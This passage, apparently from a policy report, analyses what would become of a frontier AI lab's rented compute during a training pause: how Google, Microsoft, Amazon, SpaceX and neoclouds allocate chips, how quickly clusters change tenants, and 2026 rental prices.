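The remaining possibility is that the lab wants the chips to stay idle, perhaps to resume quickly, protect its models from outsiders or keep the chips away from a competitor. In the example, refusing to share the cluster would cost the lab its half of the new rent, $500 million. Anthropic could afford that, since it is only about 3% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

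A larger and longer refusal would be much harder to justify to shareholders. At the same prices, half the rent on 1 GW for a year would be $10 billion. Renting out that much capacity at once would push prices down, but the lab would probably still give up several billion dollars by refusing.

A lab with a reserved cluster could also let the owner rent it out, but only to companies that don't train frontier models, such as drug designers. A lab that had only promised to spend money on a shared cloud couldn't insist on this, because the owner wouldn't need its consent to serve other customers. But the condition would be hard to enforce. If the new user had the same privacy terms as OpenAI, CoreWeave could see how busy the machines were but couldn't inspect the user's data to find out what it was training.

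## How owners share capacity between their own AI teams and customers

If a lab gave up its chips, SpaceX would probably be the most likely owner to train its own models on them. Microsoft gives its own products and researchers priority for new chips, but it has sold unexpected extra capacity to customers. Google has promised much of its supply to outside customers, including Anthropic. Oracle and CoreWeave have no frontier models to train, so they would look for another customer.

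| Owner | Own AI team | How it divides its chips |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini | Plans for DeepMind's training first, but gives just over half of its AI compute to its cloud business |
| Microsoft | Makes the MAI models | New chips go to its own products, then research, then cloud customers |
| Amazon | Size unknown | Probably rents more than half of its Trainium2 chips to Anthropic |
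| SpaceX | SpaceXAI, which makes Grok | Trains Grok at Colossus II and rents out Colossus 1 and part of Colossus II |
| Oracle, CoreWeave and other neoclouds | No frontier team | Mainly rent them out |

### How Google divides its TPUs

In April 2026 an analyst asked Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, who gets chips when there aren't enough. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Pichai answered that planning starts with what DeepMind needs to train frontier models, "because it's a foundation for everything we do". Google then makes long-range plans for Search, YouTube and its cloud business, and weighs the return it expects from each. Pichai added that cloud revenue would have been higher if Google could have met demand.

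In The Star's *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg story, current and former Google employees say that paying customers sometimes get computing capacity ahead of them. Andrew Dai, for example, wanted to improve how Gemini understands images, but concluded that he couldn't get enough compute and left to found a startup. Dai also said that a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter.

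Both accounts can be true if the priority covers the main Gemini models but not DeepMind's other work. In that case, the next big Gemini run would already have most of the chips it needed, and any TPUs that Anthropic gave up would mainly help researchers with smaller projects, which could still improve later models.

In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, finance chief Anat Ashkenazi said just over half of the company's AI compute would go to the cloud business in 2026. Outside customers don't get all of that, because Google Cloud also runs Gemini for businesses. The table below shows roughly how Google's chips were divided at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's central estimates.

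| Use | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Owned but not yet running | 1,560,000 |
| Outside cloud customers, including Anthropic | 1,110,000 |
| DeepMind's research and Gemini for consumers | 970,000 |
| Ads, recommendations and other Google products | 740,000 |
| Gemini for business customers | 600,000 |

The two rows for DeepMind and Gemini make up about 46% of the compute that was running. Epoch's range for that share is 32% to 67%, and much of the split is guesswork.

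### Is DeepMind short of compute?

At the end of 2025, Google had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents running for purposes other than DeepMind and Gemini. That was slightly more than OpenAI was using in total.

Google's chip holdings also grew from about 1.36 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 4.98 million a year later, or about 300,000 a month. If Anthropic gave up TPUs equivalent to 300,000 H100s, Google would gain about a month of growth at that rate. Even without a pause, Google could have given DeepMind that much by promising less to customers.

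Anna Goldie, a former DeepMind researcher, told Bloomberg that the company offered her more computing power when she was about to leave. This suggests that managers can find chips for a researcher when they want to. Google therefore largely chooses how much of its computing power DeepMind gets, although it can't freely take back TPUs it has already promised to customers.

Money affects how owners share capacity. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reported that Alphabet's capital spending reached a record $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its free cash flow, the cash left over after that spending, was minus $9.1 billion. Google Cloud made an operating profit of $11.1 billion in the same quarter (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026), so customers' payments help fund the chips that DeepMind uses.

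When customers are waiting for compute, the real cost to Google of giving DeepMind a chip is the rent it turns down. At $16 million per megawatt a year, the price used earlier for recent deals, that rent is about $1.80 per H100-equivalent per hour. Epoch thinks that supplying DeepMind's compute may cost Google less than $1 per H100-equivalent per hour. For a gigawatt, the lost rent is $16 billion a year, nearly as much as the $16.8 billion in company-wide costs that Alphabet reported for 2025, which were mostly for AI research.

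Suppose Anthropic gave back 400,000 H100-equivalents of TPUs. If Google thought DeepMind already had enough compute, it would give DeepMind none of them. If Google divided them the way it divided its running compute in 2025, DeepMind would get 184,000, increasing its compute by about 12%. If Google saw a chance to overtake Anthropic and gave DeepMind all of them, the increase would be 25%. These percentages are based on DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025, so they would be smaller today if its compute has grown.

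*Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) argues that Google has already chosen its customers over DeepMind. It estimates that more than 20% of the TPUs shipping from July 2026 to the end of 2027 are direct sales for Anthropic, on top of the TPUs that Google rents to it. A pause wouldn't automatically return the sold TPUs to Google, because it no longer owns them.

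Revenue could explain the choice. Kan and colleagues put Gemini's annualized revenue at $12 billion in the second quarter of 2026. By the end of 2027, they expect Google Cloud to earn over $73 billion a year from running AI for outside customers and another $120 billion from selling TPUs. The gap is very large, although the figures are for different years and leave out what Gemini contributes to Search.

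The same article gave DeepMind essentially no chance of returning to the frontier after a change of leadership in August. That now looks far too pessimistic, since Gemini 4 is among the strongest public models. Google therefore has a team that could make good use of a competitor's chips.

### Microsoft puts its own products first

Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said on the company's January 2026 earnings call that new AI chips go first to Microsoft's own products, mainly the AI assistants Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, then to research and product development, with the remainder going to Azure customers.

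Azure's revenue had grown 39% over the year. Hood said growth would have been "over 40" if Microsoft had given Azure all the AI chips that came online in the previous two quarters. One percentage point was worth very roughly $200 million a quarter, but Microsoft may have turned down much more revenue than that, because Hood didn't say how far over 40 growth would have been.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, defended this policy in October 2025. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* quotes him as saying that the company has to fund its own research and models because they will set it apart in the long run. He also said he felt better the day after turning business away.

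Hood was describing chips that Microsoft had planned for, so her comments are weaker evidence that Microsoft would itself use chips that OpenAI gave up at short notice. Those chips would be more like unexpected extra capacity than a planned delivery, and Microsoft has sold at least some of its unexpected capacity to Azure customers. In January, it said that using its machines more efficiently had let it move some capacity to Azure during the quarter. In July, Microsoft (2026) reported that further efficiency gains and early deliveries had produced more capacity for Azure, which was "quickly monetized".

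If Microsoft gave chips to its own products, it wouldn't necessarily use them to train new models. Its Copilot assistants run models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Microsoft's own. If OpenAI stopped training on a group of chips in Atlanta, Microsoft might use them to run OpenAI's existing models for Copilot users.

Microsoft's own team is growing. In July the company said it had more than a dozen new MAI models, including its first reasoning model, and emphasized how cheap they were to run. According to Epoch AI, the labs at Google and Meta appeared much more advanced than Microsoft's in early 2026. Extra chips might help Microsoft catch up without advancing the state of the art.

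Like Google, Microsoft could expand its own training without waiting for a tenant to pause. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, it added about a gigawatt of capacity, roughly equal to all of OpenAI's research and development compute across every supplier at the end of 2025.

Microsoft could also respond to a pause by buying fewer chips. Hood told analysts in July that if demand weakened, the company could slow its purchases of processors, which make up most of its capital spending. OpenAI's old chips would then take the place of new ones, and Microsoft's total capacity would grow more slowly. But while AI chips are scarce, Nvidia would probably find other buyers for the ones Microsoft didn't want.

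### Amazon's dependence on one tenant

Amazon is harder to assess. Epoch AI says it knows little about the scale of Amazon's or Microsoft's frontier AI work, and that both companies' teams could already have a lot of compute.

Amazon's Trainium2 chips provide the best evidence of how an owner shares its capacity. Amazon had installed 1.4 million of them by early 2026, which would draw about 1.2 GW. Epoch thinks it plausible that these chips supplied half of Anthropic's 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. If so, Anthropic had about 58% of all Trainium2 capacity, which would have left about 0.5 GW for Amazon's own teams and all its other customers.

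If Anthropic had given up half of its share, the Trainium2 capacity available to everyone else would have grown by 70%. Amazon could struggle to find outside customers for that much at once, because Anthropic is by far the largest of them and Trainium needs its own software. Amazon's researchers might then get the chips because they could start using them sooner. Amazon's stake in Anthropic gives it a reason not to push Anthropic out, but Amazon could end up with spare chips without doing so.

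### SpaceX as landlord and rival

In a prospectus passage quoted by Willison, SpaceX told investors in May that it could develop its own AI while renting "select compute capacity" to others. It had room to do both because it was expanding so fast. Epoch estimates that Colossus 1 and Colossus II had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and SpaceX was aiming for around 1.4 million at Colossus II alone. If it rented out half of that, it would still have about 700,000 for Grok, more than the 615,000 SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025.

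If Anthropic left, SpaceX would get back enough compute to more than double what SpaceXAI had a year ago. HSBC's price estimates imply that Anthropic will be renting at least 740 MW once SpaceX finishes delivery. At Epoch's figure of about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt for a mix of recent Nvidia chips, that is at least 700,000 H100-equivalents.

Kan and colleagues think SpaceX has deliberately kept this possibility open. In their view, SpaceX and Meta rent out spare capacity at attractive prices but can still "claw everything back" for their own researchers. They contrast this with Google, which has sold capacity to its competitors on long contracts. The notice terms in Anthropic's SpaceX contracts fit their description of SpaceX.

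The rent is a reason for SpaceX not to give all the chips to Grok. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would provide about half of SpaceX's revenue if the rest of the business stayed at its third-quarter size. SpaceX would lose that income if Anthropic left. It could replace much of it by renting the chips to another customer, but not by using them all for Grok.

Google is the obvious new tenant, since it already rents from SpaceX and reportedly wants more. It is renting while Anthropic uses many of Google's own TPUs, which suggests that Google can't easily get those TPUs back. Google may also want Nvidia chips for customers whose software doesn't run on TPUs.

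SpaceX and Google, the most likely other users of Anthropic's SpaceX capacity, both have frontier labs. SpaceX could use the chips for Grok immediately. If Google rented them instead, it might give them to DeepMind or to its cloud customers.

### Owners with no frontier team

Nick Robbins, a vice president at CoreWeave, says in The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* that the company allocates each megawatt to whatever will bring "the highest return for the longest". He was explaining why CoreWeave buys Nvidia chips instead of TPUs, but the same rule would favor a customer willing to sign a long contract.

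Neither CoreWeave nor Oracle has a reason to want OpenAI or Anthropic to fall behind. But both companies also serve other frontier developers, so a competing lab could still get the chips. CoreWeave's two biggest customers provided 45% and 20% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch thinks they were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta has a $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave through 2031, and reportedly has a $20 billion deal with Oracle that neither company has officially confirmed.

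If OpenAI gave up part of Abilene, for example, Oracle could offer it to Meta, but Meta would have to outbid everyone else who wanted the chips. DeepMind, by contrast, would need only a decision by Google's management to get TPUs that Google already owned.

### Why owners might prefer customers

Investors watch cloud growth closely, so a company's share price can fall if it keeps too many chips for itself. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft’s stock declines after Azure cloud growth dips below 40%* (2026) reported that Microsoft's shares fell more than 5% in after-hours trading on the day of Hood's remarks. One analyst on the call thought investors were worried that capital spending was growing faster than expected while Azure was growing more slowly.

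Microsoft kept investing in its own research anyway. Azure's growth had recovered to 43% by the June quarter, so the company didn't have to choose between pleasing investors and developing its own models. A company with weaker cloud growth might find it harder to give its researchers chips that become available.

**Orders from other customers.** Google Cloud's backlog, the orders it hasn't yet delivered, nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 to $462 billion. Google expected to turn just over half of it into revenue within two years, an average of more than $115 billion a year. Its cloud revenue at the time was $20 billion a quarter, or $80 billion a year. Some of the backlog is for TPUs that Google will sell outright, but much of the rest requires computing capacity, which returned TPUs would help provide.

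A backlog can also make demand look broader than it is. OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog in January. If OpenAI paused training, it might still owe the money, but it wouldn't be competing for chips to train on. The other $344 billion is a better guide to how else Microsoft could use those chips, although it includes software subscriptions that need few AI chips.

Microsoft's later figures better support the expectation that customers will take the capacity. Its backlog had risen to $678 billion by the end of June, and all the growth in that quarter came from customers other than frontier labs.

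Google rents computing capacity to Anthropic and owns shares in it, but those shares may do little to deter Google from helping DeepMind overtake Anthropic. Suppose Google owned 14.99% of Anthropic, its agreed limit, and Anthropic lost $100 billion in market value because Gemini overtook Claude. Google's shares would lose about $15 billion in value, but Google would still gain overall if its own business gained more than that.

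The same calculation is less favorable for Amazon. Its stake in Anthropic is worth far more than Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon, and its AI team would probably win fewer of Anthropic's customers than Google's would. SpaceX isn't among Anthropic's known major shareholders, so it may have no such stake to lose.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also buy Anthropic's models, as Forlini reported, so they would lose something if Anthropic fell far behind, at least until their own models were just as good. Microsoft is already preparing for this. Nadella said in July that its products now run on a system in which "every model is substitutable".

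### Anthropic's warning and the owners' conduct

Anthropic's warning in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers could put their own needs first is weak evidence that any of them plans to, because a prospectus lists many things that might go wrong. Hood's remarks are much stronger evidence because they describe something Microsoft was already doing.

Yet no owner is known to have taken running chips away from OpenAI or Anthropic to train its own models. In 2026, Anthropic signed bigger contracts with Google and Microsoft and rented more of SpaceX's clusters. Its commitments to Google grew even as some Google researchers complained that they couldn't get enough compute.

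These deals are an imperfect guide to what owners would do if a lab paused training, though, because in each one the lab wanted all the capacity it could get. SpaceX could use its chips for Grok or rent them to a customer that would pay a very high price. If Anthropic stopped training and gave up the chips, SpaceX would have to choose between Grok and the next-best tenant, who might pay less or take months to arrive.

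A pause in training could also make the owner's researchers more eager for chips. When every lab is expanding, an extra 12% of compute might help DeepMind only a little. If Anthropic stopped training for six months, the same chips could help DeepMind overtake it, and Google's managers might accept a lower return for a while.

Owners would probably favor their own teams when allocating new chips before they took capacity from a cluster that a lab was already using. Microsoft already divides new chips this way. A lab could therefore keep all its existing chips during a pause while its supplier's own team grew faster.

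## How readily another tenant could take over a cluster

When a company has given up AI computing capacity, another has usually wanted it within weeks. If a lab paused, a new tenant could probably be working on a running Nvidia cluster within a month or two of signing. Finding tenants for clusters of Google's or Amazon's chips would be harder, and sites still under construction would more likely open late.

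### Capacity that has changed hands

| Capacity | Given up by | Taken by | When | Time without a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, over 300 MW | SpaceX's AI team | Anthropic | May 2026 | None known, though SpaceX had underused it |
| CoreWeave capacity worth nearly $12 billion | Microsoft, which had an option on it | OpenAI | March 2025 | None known |
| Abilene expansion, 672 MW, unbuilt | OpenAI and Oracle | Microsoft | March 2026 | About three weeks without a taker |
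| Data-center projects and leases, about 2,000 MW | Microsoft | Google and Meta took some | Early 2025 | Unknown |
| About 50,000 H200 chips at SpaceX | Anthropic | Nobody yet | Early 2027 | None yet |

Colossus 1 is the only large running cluster on the list that has already passed from one lab to another. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic would get all of it, more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, within the month. According to SpaceX's filing, as quoted by Willison, Anthropic's fee was reduced in May and June while the capacity ramped up. That fee also covered part of Colossus II, so the handover of Colossus 1 alone may have taken less than two months.

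According to a Bloomberg report retold in 凤凰网's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), SpaceX had planned to train its own best models across Colossus 1 and two other campuses, but Colossus 1 was more than 10 miles from the others and its aging network caused delays. The cluster also mixes several generations of chips, so in a training job that keeps every chip in step, the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones.

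None of this mattered much to Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX’s Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026) reported that the company wanted the chips to answer requests from its Pro and Max subscribers. Each request needs only a few chips, so a cluster that is poorly suited to its owner's training runs can still be valuable to the next user.

The CoreWeave case was faster but simpler. Semafor's *Microsoft chose not to exercise $12 billion Coreweave option* (2025) reported that OpenAI had signed for the capacity the week before the news came out. Microsoft held only an option to buy more, so CoreWeave probably had no Microsoft work to clear off the machines.

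It is less clear how much of the capacity Microsoft gave up went to other tenants. Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen counted about 2 GW of canceled or deferred Microsoft projects in the US and Europe, according to the trade publication DCD. They found that Google and Meta had taken some of the space, but neither DCD nor Fidelity's *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*, a Reuters story, gives the amount. DCD places Meta's share in Europe, while the Reuters story places it in the US. Microsoft was soon expanding again, and a year later it added nearly $50 billion of data-center leases in a single quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026).

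In late November 2026, SemiAnalysis told clients that Anthropic would not renew its rental of a SpaceX cluster of about 50,000 H200s. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) reposts a Chinese news story on the report. This is the closest case so far to a lab handing back chips in a pause, though Anthropic's reasons aren't public and it may simply have newer chips to replace these. SpaceX was already offering the cluster to others for early 2027 at about $5 per chip-hour, 23% below the market price, which would bring in about $2.2 billion a year.

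### How long a handover takes

On Oracle's December 2025 earnings call, an analyst asked what the company would do with its data centers if a customer couldn't meet its contract commitments. Co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said that once a customer turns off a machine, Oracle can wipe it and "hand it to another customer in less than one hour", according to Computer Weekly's *Oracle expects to increase OCI margins by 30-40%*. Converge Digest's summary of the call adds that large AI customers typically get new capacity running in two to three days.

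Magouyrk was reassuring investors who feared that Oracle was borrowing too much for a few customers, so he had an incentive to give the fastest figures. The one-hour figure is also for a single machine. A lab that takes over a cluster of 100,000 chips has to test the network between them, move in its data and adapt its software to the site. Copying 10 petabytes over a 100-gigabit-per-second link, for example, takes about nine days.

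SpaceX's ramp of up to two months is a better guide for a whole cluster. Oracle's new data centers seem to take about as long. Magouyrk said on the December earnings call that Oracle pays for a finished site for "a couple of months" before revenue catches up (AllMind AI's transcript, *Q2 2026 Oracle Corp Earnings Call*). Machines that already work should need less time. CoreWeave doesn't seem to have published a comparable figure.

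Agreeing on terms can take much longer than the technical work. Tom's Hardware reported that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI discussed the Abilene expansion from mid-2025 until early March 2026 without reaching an agreement. A careful tenant would also want to know how reliable a site is. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that winter weather damaged some of Abilene's liquid-cooling equipment early in 2026 and put buildings out of service for days.

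A six-week pause is therefore too short for another tenant to take over a big cluster, unless the owner has a customer waiting and a contract ready. In a six-month pause, a new tenant could get four months or more of useful work from it.

### Which chips suit which tenants

**Nvidia.** Almost every AI developer can use Nvidia chips, because the common programming tools run on them and most engineers know how to use them. Even Google and Anthropic, which use other chips heavily, rent Nvidia chips from SpaceX. The chips' generation still matters, because a lab training a frontier model would prefer 100,000 identical new chips on one fast network to a mixture like Colossus 1.

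**TPUs.** Google DeepMind and Anthropic train frontier models on TPUs, and Apple has trained language models on them. A developer that has used only Nvidia chips can move standard code across fairly easily, but it would need to rewrite and test the hand-tuned routines that make a large training run efficient. This could take months, which is too long for a tenant that may have to leave when the pause ends. Besides DeepMind, Meta may be a candidate, since it already rents from Google.

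Amazon's Trainium chips have fewer users. Anthropic trains on them, and so does Amazon. OpenAI has agreed to use some Trainium capacity under its enlarged Amazon contract, so it could perhaps take over part of Anthropic's capacity. Smaller customers are more likely to run existing models on Trainium than to train new ones, since Amazon can adapt the software for a popular model once and offer the result to everyone.

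The chips that OpenAI is designing with Broadcom will be the hardest for another tenant to take over. They are designed for OpenAI's models, no other company has software for them, and OpenAI might not want to share its own. If OpenAI no longer needed them, they would probably run its older models or sit idle.

On all these chips, serving a model is easier than training one. A new user can start with a few racks and add more as the software improves, without waiting for the whole cluster to work as one machine.

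### The rental market in late 2026

For most of 2026, owners had little spare capacity to offer. In August, CoreWeave's chief executive called its near-term capacity "effectively sold out", and its backlog had reached $104.2 billion, 246% more than a year earlier (Gerut (2026)). Oracle has said that 97.5% of its AI chips were in use, according to *While Oracle Will Rake in Big Bucks on AI*, a reposted article. Sellers may exaggerate demand, but customers were also signing contracts of about five years for nearly all the new chips, so few companies could rent for less than three years.

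Contract prices for B300 and GB300 chips, recent members of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, then fell 10% in November, according to SemiAnalysis data reported in 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). For most types of contract, this was the first monthly fall on record. SpaceX cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 per chip-hour to between $10 and $12, which is about what it charges Anthropic and Google for much larger ones. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply".

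SemiAnalysis blames the fall on new supply and sees no drop in demand. Nvidia is working with several smaller cloud companies to bring more than 600 MW online, mostly for leases of one to three years. New US export rules have put about 300 MW that foreign customers used to rent back on the market. SpaceX is also building up to 3 GW and plans to rent out some of it on short leases.

Elon Musk replied that rents are still rising sharply for large clusters with fast networks, and that the falls are mostly in clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips that don't need a fast network. His word alone isn't strong evidence, because SpaceX owns large clusters and wants high rents for them. But he was also trying to rent GB300s for SpaceX at the time, and would accept only chips that were already running. He would have had less reason to hurry if he expected plenty of cheap capacity soon.

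The price data aren't good enough to settle this. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) shows rental prices for two similar Blackwell chips moving in opposite directions in the last week of November. Price levels vary even more between indexes. In mid-October one index put actual H100 rentals at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)). A month later another index put the H200, an H100 with more memory, at $6.53 an hour even after a 16% fall.

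Tighter credit could also reduce the number of possible tenants. Musk overstated the problem when he warned that lenders had shut out companies that depend on AI data centers, since Cape Fear Advisors record the $63 billion financing of Anthropic's next TPUs in the same week. But Broadcom backed that deal, and a neocloud without such a backer might struggle to borrow the deposit for a large cluster, let alone commit to years of rent.

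### What a gigawatt would fetch

Suppose Anthropic gave up 1 GW, about 40% of the 2.5 GW it may have been running in the third quarter. Training and research could plausibly account for that share. If the chips were recent Nvidia models, they would have the computing power of about 945,000 H100s.

Customers worldwide could use a gigawatt of compute. Judging by Google's share, the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and was adding around 2 million a month. A gigawatt is about two weeks' growth at that rate, and less at today's faster rate.

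But most new chips have a tenant long before they arrive, so the freed gigawatt would compete in the much smaller market for unreserved capacity. The 900 MW from Nvidia's partners and the export rules, together with whatever buyers expected from SpaceX, pushed contract prices down by 10%. SpaceX also felt it had to offer 50,000 older chips at 23% below the market. A gigawatt offered all at once would probably need a discount of more than 23%.

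A reasonable guess for a lease of about a year is $6 to $8 per chip-hour, compared with the $10 to $12 that SpaceX was charging in November. The table converts these prices using Abilene's ratio of about 485 GB200 chips per megawatt.

| Price per chip-hour | Per megawatt a year | 1 GW for a year |
|---|---|---|
| $11.00 | $47 million | $47 billion |
| $8.00 | $34 million | $34 billion |
| $6.00 | $25 million | $25 billion |
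| $3.80 | $16 million | $16 billion |

The last row shows roughly what labs pay under recent long contracts. Short-term rents could fall by about two-thirds from $11 and still cover that amount, so low prices alone are unlikely to leave a modern Nvidia cluster idle. This would not be true of a cluster of old chips, or of TPUs that only two or three companies could use.

The total cost is a bigger obstacle than the price per chip. Google's deal with SpaceX, one of the largest short-term rentals known, costs about $11 billion a year. Even at $6, filling the gigawatt would take more than two deals of that size. A tenant willing to sign for five years would expect a price closer to the bottom row, but a lab that meant to resume training couldn't offer a lease that long.

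The owner would also do better to release the capacity in stages. Offering 100 MW a month might barely affect the market, but some of the chips would sit idle for nine months. At $16 million per megawatt a year, the lab would pay about $6 billion for the idle time.

A long pause would weaken the market further if the lab also stopped taking new deliveries. Patel attributes a third of new compute to OpenAI and Anthropic together. If they split that third evenly, one lab's absence would leave about another gigawatt without a user every three months, even at the growth rate of late 2025. If both labs paused, owners would lose their two best customers and the $6 guess would be too high.

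### Who would take it

**The other lab.** OpenAI and Anthropic have the best record of taking large blocks of capacity quickly. OpenAI took the CoreWeave capacity that Microsoft declined, and Anthropic took Colossus 1. Amodei said in May that Anthropic's revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, when the company had planned for tenfold growth. If one lab paused, its customers could move to the other and cause another such surge. But OpenAI might struggle to pay for a whole gigawatt, because the $25 billion cost is about half the annual revenue it was reporting in October.

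**Meta.** After Oracle and OpenAI ended their plans to expand the Abilene data center, Meta considered leasing the site, and Nvidia helped with the talks, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). Like Microsoft, Meta added nearly $50 billion of leases in one quarter. It can pay from its advertising profits, so tight credit would affect it less. But Anthropic was asking to rent data-center space from Meta in July, which suggests Meta may have had some to spare.

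Musk wants to run Grok for users on the GB300s so that SpaceX can train new models on every chip at Colossus II that it hasn't rented out. Renting chips only for serving can thus free a company's other chips for training. If a paused lab gave up its cluster on condition that nobody trained frontier models on it, the cluster might still speed up a competitor's next model.

Microsoft and Google both have cloud customers waiting for capacity. Either could rent a cluster and resell it in smaller pieces, so the owner wouldn't have to find dozens of tenants.

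For most of the year, five-year contracts have shut small new labs and companies that only serve open-weight models out of the market. They would welcome short leases. Buyers can now reserve 20,000 GB300s from a single supplier for February 2027, and many of these companies would need far fewer. Together they might take several hundred megawatts, but each would want its own price, support and security checks.

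The biggest clusters would probably go to frontier developers, because few other companies can use or afford 100,000 networked chips. Smaller blocks would be more likely to stop being used for frontier training. If Anthropic gave up older SpaceX chips in lots of 5,000, for example, lesser-known companies might end up using most of them to answer customers' questions.

### Sites that don't exist yet

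Much of what the labs have signed for is still undeveloped land, unfinished buildings or chips on order from Nvidia. The Abilene expansion is the best example of a new tenant taking over such a site. Bloomberg reported in early March 2026 that OpenAI and Oracle had dropped the expansion after trouble over financing and changes in OpenAI's needs. OpenAI said it had chosen to put the capacity elsewhere. On March 27, the developer Crusoe announced that Microsoft would take two new buildings and a 900 MW power plant (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*).

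Microsoft will have to wait to use the site. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026) listed it at zero megawatts in July and projects that the buildings will begin operating in September and November 2027, about a year and a half after the deal. Any pause shorter than that would end before Microsoft had used any chips there.

The expansion was also unusually attractive. Crusoe had a plan to power it, had begun clearing land the previous November, and was building a similar campus next door. A site without power would be harder to lease, especially if one of the world's two biggest tenants had just stopped buying.

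Waiting often costs little for a company that leases a data center from a developer and rents the computing capacity to an AI lab. Oracle's finance chief said on the December call that Oracle pays nothing on its data-center leases until the developer hands over a finished site, and that it buys the chips very late in construction. If OpenAI paused, Oracle could put off ordering chips for a half-built campus in New Mexico or Michigan. The developer would be worse off, because it has construction loans to repay and receives no rent until the building is ready.

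The parties can also move the contract's dates. In 2025 a developer fell behind on a CoreWeave site, and the affected customer agreed to later start and end dates, so the contract kept its full value (Fortune (2025)). A paused lab could ask for the same change. Microsoft went further when it cut back in 2025, stopping or delaying buildings and orders for cooling and electrical equipment while it kept preparing land, according to The Decoder.

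How quickly another tenant could take over also depends on who supplies the chips. Oracle has signed more than $29 billion of contracts in which customers bring their own hardware or pay up front. If a customer that was bringing its own chips pulled out before they arrived, Oracle would be left with an empty building, and the next tenant would have to find its own chips or wait for Oracle to buy some. Nvidia could meanwhile sell the first customer's chips to another buyer with a building ready, so a competitor might get the chips years before one took over the site.
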